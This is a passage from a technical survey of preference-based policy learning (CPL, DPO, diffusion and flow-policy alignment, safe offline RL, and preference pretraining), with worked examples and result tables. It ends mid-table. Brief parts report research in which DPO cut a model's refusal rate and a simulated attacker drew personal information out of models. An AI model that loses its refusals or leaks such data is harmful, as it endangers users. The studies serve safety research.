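and the best policy is π\*(a|s) = exp((Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s))/α). The bracket is the advantage, so

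A\*(s,a) = α · log π\*(a|s).

Suppose hooking the handle has a Q-value of 0.8, bumping the drawer has a Q-value of 0.4, and α is 0.4. Then V\* is about 0.93, the advantages are −0.13 and −0.53, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Both advantages are negative because V\* includes the bonus for randomness.

Putting this into the regret model gives each segment a score,

S = α · Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

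and the CPL loss for a pair is −log[exp(S⁺)/(exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻))]. With α = 1 and no discounting, exp(S) is the product of the policy's probabilities for the recorded actions. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 in the preferred clip and 0.4 and 0.5 in the rejected one, the products are 0.30 and 0.20. The policy therefore predicts the label with probability 0.6, for a loss of 0.51.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the best policy from unlimited labels that follow the regret model. They also prove that with any amount of data, CPL learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function. The second guarantee is weak because every policy that gives all actions some probability is optimal for some reward.

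DPO is the one-step case. If a segment contains a single action and nothing follows it, the advantage is r(s,a) − V\*(s). When both segments start in the same state, V\*(s) cancels and the regret model becomes the Bradley-Terry model on rewards. Replacing the bonus for randomness with a KL penalty toward π_ref changes the advantage to α · log(π/π_ref), and the loss becomes DPO's, with α replacing β. Keeping the reference policy for longer segments gives a multistep version of DPO, which Hejna and colleagues also tested.

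### A policy can move to an action nobody judged

Comparing only two of three actions does not determine the probability of the third. Suppose a labeler prefers the first action to the second. When α = 1, a policy with action probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and one with (0.05, 0.03, 0.92) both predict this label with probability 5/8, so both have a CPL loss of 0.47.

DPO has the same tie, because dividing the first two probabilities by 10 lowers both log-ratios by the same amount and leaves the margin unchanged. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss on a finite set of pairs contains no term for the third action.

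The comparison matrix has one row for each comparison and one column for each state-action pair. Its entries are +1 for an action in the preferred segment, −1 for an action in the rejected segment and 0 elsewhere. (With discounting, the nonzero entries are γᵗ and −γᵗ.) The loss depends only on the product of this matrix and the vector of the policy's log-probabilities, so the same problem arises whenever two different policies give the same product. Here the matrix has one row, (1, −1, 0). Going from the first policy to the second changes the log-probabilities by (−2.30, −2.30, +1.53), which changes the product by −2.30 + 2.30 + 0 = 0.

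The matrix's null space is the set of changes for which every row gives zero. These changes leave the loss unchanged. In the example, every policy (5x, 3x, 1 − 8x) with x between 0 and 1/8 has the same loss.

Real preference sets leave far more freedom. The sparse Meta-World set has 10,000 comparisons, so its matrix has at most 10,000 independent rows, but the dataset has 625,000 recorded steps, and most possible actions are not recorded. The dense set has over 3 million comparisons, but each row is the difference between two of the same 2,500 segments, so at most 2,499 rows are independent. Dense labels can give more precise estimates of the gaps between those segments, but they leave even more directions unconstrained. A neural network can't set every log-probability independently, which reduces the freedom somewhat, but it still has to choose actions in states where no label indicates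 which action is better.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

Developers of language models have seen the same problem, with the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers often falling during DPO. The null space explains why the loss permits this, but not why training goes in that direction. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied the cause in a simple setting. They gave a model a statement and asked for a one-word reply on whether it agreed. Each DPO run used a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. The table shows the preferred word's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

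| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Some of these drops are harmless. When the probability of "Yes" fell in Llama, it shifted mainly to variants such as "yes". But when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the probability often shifted to a word with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

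DPO can make the preferred word less likely because of how a language model scores words. The model represents the context and each word as lists of numbers, and a word scores highly when its list points in a similar direction to the context's. DPO pushes the context toward the difference between the preferred word and the rejected one. Suppose the two numbers for a word measure negativity and mildness, with (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (−1, 2), because most of the negativity they share cancels out. Moving the context by that amount changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4. If the model started with probabilities of 0.90 for "No" and 0.05 for each of the others, "No" falls to 0.25 and "Yes" rises to 0.75, even though the preference loss improves.

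For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the two answers, and find that pairs with the most similar answers contribute most to the effect. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred answers.

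*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both probabilities also fall on test prompts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a small DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins comparisons more often than the current policy implies, and lowers it otherwise. For example, an answer that wins 60% of its comparisons can lose probability if the policy implies it should win 75%.

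### Giving the rejected segment less weight

Hejna and colleagues break the tie by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

−log[exp(S⁺)/(exp(S⁺) + exp(λS⁻))].

With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the first policy in the three-action example has a loss of −log[0.5/(0.5 + √0.3)], or 0.74, and the second has a loss of −log[0.05/(0.05 + √0.03)], or 1.50. Lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount now raises the loss, because the drop in the rejected action's log-probability offsets only half of the drop in the preferred action's. The loss is therefore lower for the policy that stays with recorded actions. This is a form of pessimism, and it would discourage the third action even if that action were excellent.

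The correction matters even more for continuous actions. Hejna and colleagues' Meta-World policies have a fixed variance, so CPL uses the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one as log π(a|s). Suppose the preferred action is 0 and the rejected action is 1. If the policy outputs 0, its squared distance to the rejected action is 1 greater than its squared distance to the preferred one. If it outputs −5, the difference is 36 − 25 = 11, so the unweighted loss is lower, and it would be lower still at −50. With λ = 0.5, the loss is smallest at −1, so the output no longer grows without limit but still overshoots the preferred action. In general, the loss is smallest at −λ/(1 − λ), which is −3 when λ is 0.75. Limits on the robot's actions and labels from nearby states reduce the overshoot in practice, but it is still a good reason not to set λ close to 1.

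The idea comes from An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their method, DPPO, is unrelated to the diffusion fine-tuning method of the same name mentioned earlier. DPPO scores a segment by the average distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, and trains the policy to be closer to the preferred segment than to the other. Without λ, only the difference between the two distances matters, so distances of 0.1 and 0.5 are treated the same as 2.1 and 2.5.

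DPPO also introduced the preference predictor that Hejna and colleagues used to label D4RL's recordings. An extra term keeps the predicted preference near 50% when two segments overlap almost completely, since a person could hardly tell them apart.

Another remedy is to add comparisons with the missing actions. In *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026) contrast successful recordings with both failures and synthetic behavior from outside the dataset. In the three-action example, ranking the first action above the third adds the row (1, 0, −1). The loss on this row is 0.34 for the first policy and 2.97 for the second, so the two policies no longer tie. However, the added label is an assumption, because nobody has seen the third action.

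*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces another direct method, OPPO. Its policy takes an extra input, a list of numbers describing a kind of behavior. The policy learns what each list means from the recordings, and the preferences determine which list to use. This keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior, but OPPO performed much worse than FB-PbRL on the exploratory data described in the previous section.

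### CPL on Meta-World

Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with preference-based IQL and with supervised fine-tuning, which clones all the segments and then only the preferred ones. They used six Meta-World tasks, with the half-successful rollouts and program-generated labels described earlier. The robot's policy received either object positions or camera images.

With object positions and sparse labels, CPL did better than both alternatives on five of the six tasks. With images and dense labels, it beat preference-based IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth. With images and sparse labels, the two performed about equally on most tasks. CPL also consistently beat cloning the rollouts with the highest true reward, so it did more than pick out good episodes.

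Training CPL from images for 200,000 steps on one graphics card took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for preference-based IQL. CPL trains only a policy, with 2.1 million parameters, while preference-based IQL also trains a reward model and two kinds of value network, for a total of 9.6 million. Hejna and colleagues also tried PPO, an online algorithm common in language-model training. PPO did not consistently outperform CPL, even though it collected 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator.

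The comparison may favor CPL because the program labeled segments by regret, as CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues reply that such labels should help preference-based IQL too, because a reward that resembles the advantage is easy to learn from. That is true if the reward model fits the labels well, but it fit them poorly when there were many comparisons per segment. On Door Open, its loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment and about 0.16 with 16. The researchers also tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings for larger sets, so some of CPL's lead with dense labels may reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

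### Mixed results with human labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL with human labels on D4RL's running robots. They kept An and colleagues' code and preference predictor, but made the policy probabilistic and replaced the loss with CPL's. The table combines scores from both papers, including two separate runs of Preference Transformer.

| Dataset | Preference-based IQL | Preference Transformer (Hejna and colleagues) | Preference Transformer (An and colleagues) | CPL | DPPO |
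|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 110 | 110 | 109 | 109 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 72 | 77 | 43 | 48 | 51 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 89 | 87 | 68 | 109 | 107 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60 | 79 | 60 | 72 | 73 |
| Average | 80 | 88 | 70 | 85 | 85 |

Whether direct methods beat Preference Transformer depends on which group's Preference Transformer results are used for comparison. When An and colleagues ran it on Walker medium-replay, its scores had a standard deviation of 40 points across five seeds, so the baseline is very unstable.

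CPL and DPPO score almost the same on all four datasets, which suggests that the regret model contributed little here. DPPO does not assume regret, yet it did about as badly as CPL on Walker medium-replay. This casts doubt on Hejna and colleagues' explanation that CPL did poorly there because the rule-based labels do not reflect regret. A likelier cause is something the two methods share, such as the preference predictor or their reliance on imitating segments.

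DPPO did best on the simulated hand. On two pen-turning datasets, An and colleagues report an average of 76, compared with 48 for Preference Transformer and 53 for IQL with the true rewards. They suggest that Q-values are hard to learn when actions have 24 dimensions. Plain cloning also does fairly well on human pen-turning demonstrations, so DPPO may do well partly because it stays close to the demonstrations. In the simulated kitchen, DPPO averaged 51, compared with 44 for Preference Transformer and 55 for IQL with the true rewards.

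### Making a trained policy safer

Direct methods can also correct a policy that performs well but takes risks. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy cloned from high-reward recordings, however dangerous the behavior, and then adjusts it with 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones.

DPO needs two actions in the same state, but safe and unsafe trajectories rarely pass through identical states. PREFINE therefore samples the second action from the policy it is training. In a safe trajectory, the recorded action is preferred and the sampled action is rejected, and in an unsafe trajectory the labels are reversed. The loss is DPO's plus a cloning term for the safe actions. Sampling from the current policy also helps with the null-space problem, because if the policy drifts to a new action in a state from a safe trajectory, that action will soon be sampled and rejected.

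Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 simulated tasks in which the robot incurs a cost for behavior such as speeding. A normalized cost below 1 counts as safe. The averages below come from their results for individual tasks. SafeDICE is an imitation method that also learns from unsafe data, and CPQ is a Q-learning method that penalizes unsafe actions.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
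| Before alignment | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
| Cloning the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 of 12 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 of 12 |
| CPQ | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 of 12 |

PREFINE has the best combination of reward and cost. On one walking task, it trained in about 1.5 hours, while SafeDICE and CPQ took more than 10. Verma and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it retains expert-level performance, because the average reward fell by about a quarter, and on the BallRun task it fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Some loss is unavoidable when a robot earns reward by moving fast and incurs cost for moving too fast.

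Without the cloning term, costs fell further, but the reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps, much as preferred answers can lose probability in language models. The automatic labels are very noisy because a sampled action may be safer than the recorded one. Verma and colleagues report mismatched labels in about 62% of comparisons on HalfCheetah and 38% on Walker, even late in the period they measured.

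A single preference label can also hide a conflict between performance and safety. A car that cuts across traffic may reach its destination sooner, so a labeler has to weigh speed against safety. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) therefore uses separate labels for which of two segments does the task better and whether each segment is safe.

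Their method, PreSa, minimizes the CPL loss with a reference policy, subject to a safety constraint. It gives each segment the score

ψ = β · Σ γᵗ log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)),

and subtracts the average score of all segments, z. The probability that the policy assigns to a "safe" label is 1/(1 + exp(−(ψ − z))), so a segment scoring 2 above average has an 88% chance of being safe. The policy must assign the correct safety labels an average probability of at least δ. During training, a multiplier on the constraint grows while the policy violates it and shrinks once the policy satisfies it. In a drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54.

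Gong and colleagues trained PreSa on 10,000 pairs per task, labeled by a program. These averages, recalculated from individual scores, cover the 17 tasks they report in full. Safe RLHF learns separate reward and cost models before training its policy.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0.33 | 1.51 | 5 of 17 |
| Cloning the safe segments | 0.27 | 1.30 | 7 of 17 |
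| Cloning the safe trajectories | 0.29 | 0.78 | 13 of 17 |
| PreSa | 0.24 | 0.67 | 14 of 17 |

PreSa is clearly safer than Safe RLHF but earns somewhat less reward. Cloning safe trajectories (third row) was nearly as safe as PreSa and earned slightly more reward. Gong and colleagues group it with methods that use the true rewards and costs, but it requires only one safe-or-unsafe label for each full episode. It is therefore the better method to try first when whole episodes can be labeled.

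Gong and colleagues also collected human labels for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human judges rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 63% for Safe RLHF and 77% for CPL trained on a single overall preference. The comparison with CPL tests whether separate safety labels help, but the difference is only about 5 drives out of 60 (10 for each of three seeds on each task), which could easily be chance.

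## Aligning diffusion and flow policies

Both DPO and CPL require the probability of each recorded action under the policy. A Gaussian policy has a short formula for this, but a diffusion policy does not. Researchers have therefore had to approximate the probability or redesign the network. They have also had to find new ways to keep the aligned policy close to its data.

### Why the probability is hard to compute

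Many denoising paths can end at the same motor command, and the command's probability depends on all of them. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowCPO* that calculating this probability exactly requires solving a differential equation for each action, which takes too long to repeat throughout training.

Cloning avoids this problem because the denoising error gives a lower bound on log π(a|s). Reducing the error on a recorded action raises the bound, and the true log-probability can't be below it. But a preference loss also has to make the rejected action less likely, and lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that. If the bound falls from −2 to −5, the true log-probability could stay at −1.

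### Replacing probabilities with denoising errors

Shan and colleagues call their method FKPD. After cloning a diffusion policy on D, it starts the alignment stage from a loss much like CPL's and makes it computable in three steps:

1. **Score denoising paths.** The log-probability of a whole path is a sum of simple Gaussian terms, one for each denoising step.
2. **Create the paths by adding noise.** The loss calls for the paths by which the policy would arrive at the recorded action. Running the policy would almost never produce exactly that action, so FKPD starts from the recorded action, adds noise, and treats the result as a denoising path in reverse.
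3. **Sample one noise level at a time.** This replaces the loss with an upper bound that is cheap to estimate.

What remains is a comparison of two denoising errors, e⁺ for the preferred segment and e⁻ for the rejected one:

loss = log(1 + exp(ρ(e⁺ − e⁻))),

where ρ sets how much the difference counts. With ρ = 1 and errors of 0.3 and 0.5, the policy predicts the label with probability 0.55.

The second step is why FKPD needs a well-trained clone. If the policy has learned D perfectly, its denoising paths and the reversed noising paths have the same distribution. The approximation gets worse as alignment moves the policy away from D.

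### Forward and reverse KL

Like the direct losses in the previous section, this loss depends only on the difference between the errors, so errors of 2.3 and 2.5 give the same loss as errors of 0.3 and 0.5.

FKPD therefore adds a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), known as the forward KL. (The name has nothing to do with the noising process, which researchers also call "forward".) By definition,

KL(π_ref‖π) = average of log π_ref(a|s) − average of log π(a|s),

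with both averages over actions drawn from π_ref. The first average doesn't depend on the new policy. For the second, Shan and colleagues use the recorded actions in place of samples from the clone. Minimizing the penalty then means maximizing the average of log π(a|s) over D, which is behavior cloning. So the alignment stage keeps cloning the old data while it learns from the preferences.

In the three-action example, the policies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.03, 0.92) fit the preference label equally well. If D contains the three actions in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, the cloning term is about 1.03 for the first policy and 2.57 for the second, so the combined loss is lower for the first.

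The usual alternative is Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced for image models in 2023. They derived it from a penalty on the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), and its loss replaces e⁺ − e⁻ with

(e⁺ − e⁻) − (e⁺_ref − e⁻_ref).

Because the reference policy is frozen, the second bracket is constant for a given pair and noise sample. It changes how large the gap between the errors must be before the pair has little effect on training. It does not keep the errors themselves small, so errors of 2.3 and 2.5 still give the same loss as 0.3 and 0.5.

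Continued cloning trains the policy to imitate the failures in D. Suppose the recordings show a good action half the time and a bad one otherwise, and labelers always prefer the good one. With ρ = 1 and a weight of μ on the cloning term, the best policy takes the good action with probability (1 + μ/2)/(1 + μ). This is 95% for μ = 0.1, but only 75% for μ = 1 and 55% for μ = 10.

The loss that Shan and colleagues finally use puts the cloning error inside the exponential:

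loss = log(1 + exp(ρ(e⁺ − e⁻ + μē − b))),

where ē is the average denoising error on D and b is a constant that keeps the expression in a range where it is nearly linear. They did this to make μ easier to choose. It also means that the pull toward D weakens on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, which a true KL penalty would not do.

### What FKPD's experiments support

On the sparse Meta-World labels, FKPD averaged a 71% success rate over six tasks, compared with 68% for CPL and 63% for preference-based IQL. It beat CPL on four tasks, with the largest gain on Drawer Open (91% against 79%), and lost on Bin Picking and Sweep Into. CPL used a Gaussian policy, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from the diffusion policy and how much from the new loss.

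The D4RL comparison is harder to interpret. Shan and colleagues write that FKPD outperformed CPL on five of six datasets, but their table shows it ahead on four. CPL was ahead by 0.1 points on Walker medium-expert and by 10.5 on Hopper medium-replay. For the D4RL tasks, they also added a critic, a preference-trained network that discards poor candidate actions before the robot acts, so some of FKPD's lead may come from the critic.

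The ablation tests the KL term more directly. The table shows the percentage change in success rate or return during the alignment stage. "Reverse KL" means the Diffusion-DPO loss.

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40 | +22 | −42 |
| Drawer Open | +47 | +7 | −74 |
| Button Press | +59 | +61 | −100 |
| Walker, medium-replay | +75 | −89 | −95 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | +65 | −34 | −98 |
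| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | +15 | −45 | −101 |

Without any KL term, alignment ruined the policy on most tasks. The policy got better at ranking segments during training, but its denoising errors rose sharply on both preferred and rejected segments. The reverse-KL version drifted in the same way, but less. It was still good enough for the Meta-World tasks, and on Button Press it did about as well as forward KL.

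Shan and colleagues also illustrate the drift with a toy model that generates points on a plane, where the reward increases toward the upper right. After alignment with reverse KL, many points lie outside the original clusters, while forward KL keeps most of them inside. However, the toy reward is correct everywhere, so the stray points are better. Leaving the data is harmful only when the preferences are unreliable outside it, as they usually are for a robot.

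### A network that outputs the density

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control*, change the network instead of approximating the loss. In their method, Efficient Diffusion Alignment (EDA), a network f takes a noisy action and outputs a single number. The predicted noise comes from its gradient:

predicted noise = −σₜ · ∇f(aₜ|s,t),

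where σₜ is the amount of noise and ∇f is the direction in which f increases fastest. Pretraining uses the ordinary denoising loss on reward-free data.

In an ordinary diffusion policy, an ideal noise predictor gives the slope of the log-density of actions, whereas f also gives its height. If f is 2.0 for a left turn and 1.3 for a right turn, the density at the left turn is e^0.7, or about 2, times the density at the right turn.

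The heights include an unknown constant that differs from state to state. This constant cancels when EDA compares actions in the same state, as Z(s) does in DPO, but it would not cancel between two segments that pass through different states. EDA would therefore need some modification to use the segment labels common in robotics.

### EDA's classification loss

EDA aligns the policy to Q-values instead of preference pairs. For each state, it draws K actions from the pretrained policy and looks up their Q-values. It then trains the new policy as a classifier that predicts which of the K actions is best. The target probability for each action is

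exp(Q(s,a)) / (sum of exp(Q) over the K actions),

and the policy's prediction is

exp(β(f_π − f_ref)) / (sum of exp(β(f_π − f_ref)) over the K actions).

Suppose K is 3 and the Q-values are 2, 1 and 0. The targets are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At the start of alignment the policy equals the reference, so every f_π − f_ref is 0 and each prediction is 1/3. Training raises f_π for the first action and lowers it for the third until the predictions match the targets. The resulting policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β).

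If K is 2 and the label only identifies the better action, this becomes the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues tested a similar version that keeps only the label of the best action and discards the Q-values. In the example, the target for the first action would rise from 0.67 to 1. This version generally did worse, and the gap grew with K. With many candidates, the one with the highest Q-value is more likely to be an unusual action whose value is overestimated, so giving it all the weight is risky.

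Chen and colleagues used K = 16 and trained the Q-function with IQL. EDA averaged 84 across 16 D4RL datasets, compared with 82 for Diffusion-QL, an earlier diffusion method, and 71 for IQL. Diffusion-QL scored slightly higher on the running robots alone. The density model mattered, since Gaussian policies trained with the same loss did worse than plain behavior cloning in early tests.

EDA's most noted result is that it kept about 95% of its performance on the running robots with only 1% of the Q-labeled data. Alignment also converged in about 20,000 gradient steps, compared with the usual million for pretraining. But the experiment reduced only the data used to adjust the policy, and the Q-function that produced the labels was already trained. The result therefore shows that a good diffusion policy is easy to align given reliable scores, but not that 1% of the rewards, or a handful of human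 judgments, would be enough to learn those scores.

### From diffusion to vision-language-action models

By 2026, much of this work had moved to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many generate the movements with a flow policy. Their preference loss uses the error in the predicted velocity instead of the denoising error, and can otherwise stay the same.

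Luu and colleagues use this approach for both diffusion and flow policies, with the progress-based labels described earlier. They follow UAPA, a 2025 method for diffusion policies by Miao and colleagues. The loss is CPL's with a reference policy, so each segment's score is how much lower the policy's error is than the reference's. The loss has no separate cloning term.

Calculating the loss at every step of a long segment would take too much memory. The policies output actions in chunks of several actions, so Luu and colleagues calculate the loss once per chunk. With GR00T N1.7, a VLA model with 3 billion parameters, a 160-step segment requires ten calculations instead of 160. They trained only the part of the model that produces actions.

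On the ten Libero tasks, alignment brought GR00T to a 72% success rate. Cloning the demonstrations and the successful attempts reached only 65%, even though it used the simulator's success signal to select the attempts. A reference-relative loss can therefore work well without forward KL. But for GR00T, Luu and colleagues also gave the rejected segment a weight of 0.25 and clipped the contribution of each step, which limits how much the policy can lower its loss by making rejected behavior unlikely.

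The expert demonstrations among the pairs also contributed. In a Robomimic test without demonstrations in the training data, alignment raised the success rate from 43% to 65% on moving a can and from 39% to 51% on fitting a nut, but lowered it from 44% to 33% on lifting a cube.

### FlowPRO on physical robots

*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence from real hardware. A two-armed robot packed cosmetics, capped pens, inserted USB plugs and filled a pencil case. When the robot made a mistake, an operator rewound it to an earlier state, restored the scene and demonstrated the right behavior. This produced a failed and a corrected trajectory from the same starting state.

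The failed and corrected trajectories soon separate, so most later states have only one recorded action. For states on the failed trajectory, a program generates a smooth path back to the corrected one and uses it as the preferred action. The robot has never performed these connecting movements, so the method relies on them being physically sensible.

The loss begins with an implicit reward for each action, r, which is positive if the policy's flow error is lower than the reference's and negative if it is higher. DPO looks only at the difference r⁺ − r⁻. FlowPRO adds a regularizer for both actions:

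½[log(1 + exp(r)) + log(1 + exp(−r))].

The regularizer is smallest at r = 0 and grows in both directions. Rewards of 1 and −1 have the same difference as −9 and −11, so DPO gives both pairs a loss of 0.13. The regularizer adds 1.6 for the first pair and 10.0 for the second. It also gives the loss a minimum at finite rewards, about 0.76 and −0.76 if the two can vary independently, whereas a larger gap always lowers the DPO loss.

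A third term clones the preferred action. For ordinary demonstrations, Wu and colleagues use the same action as both the preferred and the rejected one. The DPO term then has no effect on training, and the other two terms keep the policy close to the demonstration and the reference. Demonstrations make up 15% to 20% of each training batch.

After one round of training on the packing task, Wu and colleagues compared different combinations of these terms. The table shows success rates in percent. "New positions" are places where no object had been during the original training.

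| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13 | 5 |
| DPO and cloning | 87 | 70 |
| Cloning | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and regularizer | 88 | 81 |
| All three | 94 | 91 |

Plain DPO made the policy collapse. The implicit reward for the preferred actions fell to around −100, which means the policy had moved far from the corrections it was supposed to learn. Adding a cloning term prevented the collapse, but DPO with cloning was slightly worse than cloning alone. The cloning term kept the policy close to the preferred actions while its error on the rejected ones kept growing. Contrasting good and bad actions helped only when the regularizer limited the error on both.

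After three rounds, the full method succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts across the four tasks and two base models. Its success rates were 3 to 7 percentage points higher than those from a preference loss that compares whole trajectories.

### Guiding the policy without a pairwise loss

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *PrefPI* when they used Diffusion-DPO as a baseline. Training was unstable because the policy could lower its loss by increasing the error on rejected samples without improving on the preferred ones. They made training more stable by capping how much the rejected error could lower the loss and penalizing any increase in that error beyond the cap.

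Their own method avoids pairwise losses. One copy of the policy's behavior comes from all successful attempts, and another comes from those the user liked best. A single network can represent both by taking an extra input that says which one to produce. To choose an action, PrefPI combines their predicted velocities:

v = v_all + w(v_preferred − v_all).

With w = 1, the robot imitates the preferred attempts. A larger w exaggerates how they differ from the attempts as a whole. If v_all is 0.1 and v_preferred is 0.3, w = 5 gives 0.1 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.1, which is well beyond either value.

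PrefPI is useful when the user wants something the robot has never done. After three rounds of 50 attempts each, a real robot arm lifted an object to 19.8 cm, up from 10.7 cm. But when the wanted behavior was already common, as on three Robomimic tasks where the starting policy succeeded about half the time, repeatedly cloning the preferred attempts did as well as PrefPI or slightly better.

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) introduces Preference Flow Matching, which trains a second flow that starts at rejected samples and ends at preferred ones. The original policy proposes an action, and the second flow moves it toward the preferred kind. This leaves the original policy unchanged, but its proposals are unlabeled, so the second flow receives good ones as well as bad ones. Rho and colleagues also mention PC-Flow, a 2026 method that aligns flow models using a classifier, but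 do not include it in their comparisons.

### Does the direction of the KL matter?

These results strongly support explicitly limiting how far the policy can drift, but they support forward KL in particular less strongly. Shan and colleagues compared a cloning term that acts throughout training with a reverse-KL penalty that appears in the loss only as a constant. Calculating KL(π‖π_ref) directly for the three-action policies gives 0 for the first and 1.22 for the second, so that penalty would also rule out the unwanted policy, but they did not test it in their ablation.

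Forward KL is easier to estimate in practice. It is an average over recorded actions, so the denoising loss on D is enough to estimate it. An explicit reverse-KL penalty needs new samples from the changing policy and their probabilities, both of which take a lot of computation to get from a diffusion policy.

FlowPRO supports part of the argument, since cloning kept DPO from failing and improved the final method. But FlowPRO cloned demonstrations and corrections, whereas FKPD clones everything in D, including the failures. The regularizer without cloning also did better in new positions than DPO with cloning.

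The closest comparison of the two directions comes from image generation. Han and colleagues' FlowCPO uses forward KL toward separate target distributions of preferred and rejected images, instead of toward the reference policy. It trains one version of the model to match the preferred images and a mirrored version to match the rejected ones.

Suppose the target velocity is 1 for the preferred image and −1 for the rejected image, and the old model predicted 0. In the simplest version of FlowCPO, the mirrored model predicts −v whenever the main model predicts v. The loss is (v − 1)² + (−v + 1)², which is smallest at v = 1. A simplified flow version of DPO instead subtracts the main model's error on the rejected image. Its loss is (v − 1)² − (v + 1)² = −4v, which keeps falling as v grows.

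When the image pairs came from the model being aligned, FlowCPO scored 0.84 and FlowDPO 0.81 on a test of whether images contain the right objects, and they scored 0.87 and 0.74 on rendering text correctly. With pairs from other models, the results were mixed, and cloning only the preferred images did better on several measures. FlowCPO and FlowDPO differ in more than the direction of the KL, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that direction.

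For a robot whose dataset already contains the desired behavior, continued cloning is a sensible, low-effort default, preferably on the better recordings if someone can identify them. A regularizer on both actions in each pair, like FlowPRO's, is worth adding when the pairs share a state. A strong forward-KL term makes it harder for the robot to go beyond its recordings, if that is what the user wants. But moving too far from the recordings is also risky. In PrefPI, a simulated arm's success rate fell to about 30% when Rho and colleagues pushed it toward ever larger detours.

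## Whether to separate the stages and whether to collect new behavior

Researchers who use the two-stage recipe assume that preferences can be introduced after pretraining and that fixed data are enough for alignment. The best evidence on the first assumption comes from language models, because researchers have pretrained otherwise similar models with and without information about which text is good. The second assumption is easier to test on robots, because it is often clear when a robot's policy has started doing something new.

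### Preference scores during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested whether a model should learn to imitate bad text at all before learning to avoid it. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had to avoid offensive language, avoid personal information such as email addresses, or follow a style guide for Python code. Although the title refers to human preferences, programs rather than people scored every sentence or line of code in the training text.

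Conditional training was the best of the five methods they tried. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on the sentence's score. The model learns from both kinds of text, and the user later requests good text by starting the prompt with the "good" marker. Decision Transformer uses the same idea by conditioning on a high return.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little or no loss on language tests. Filtering out low-scoring documents also reduced bad output, but it reduced capability more on two of the three tasks. Weighted cloning, the last step of IQL, did poorly here.

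To test when to introduce the scores, Korbak and colleagues trained models normally for the first 50% or 90% of training and used the scores only for the rest. The table shows how much personal information these models produced.

| When training used the scores | Items per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| Throughout | 1.3 |
| Last half | 1.8 |
| Last tenth | 2.3 |

A simulated attacker needed ten rounds to make the first model leak as much as a model with late feedback leaked after one round. However, the first model also trained on two to ten times as many scored tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback's timing from the effect of its amount.

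### Filtering, rewriting and tagging

Later work used larger models and tested whether safe behavior survives further training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary safety training, and then trained them briefly on math problems. Right after safety training, all the models refused almost every harmful request. Differences between them appeared only after the math training, which was unrelated to safety.

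| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after math training (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
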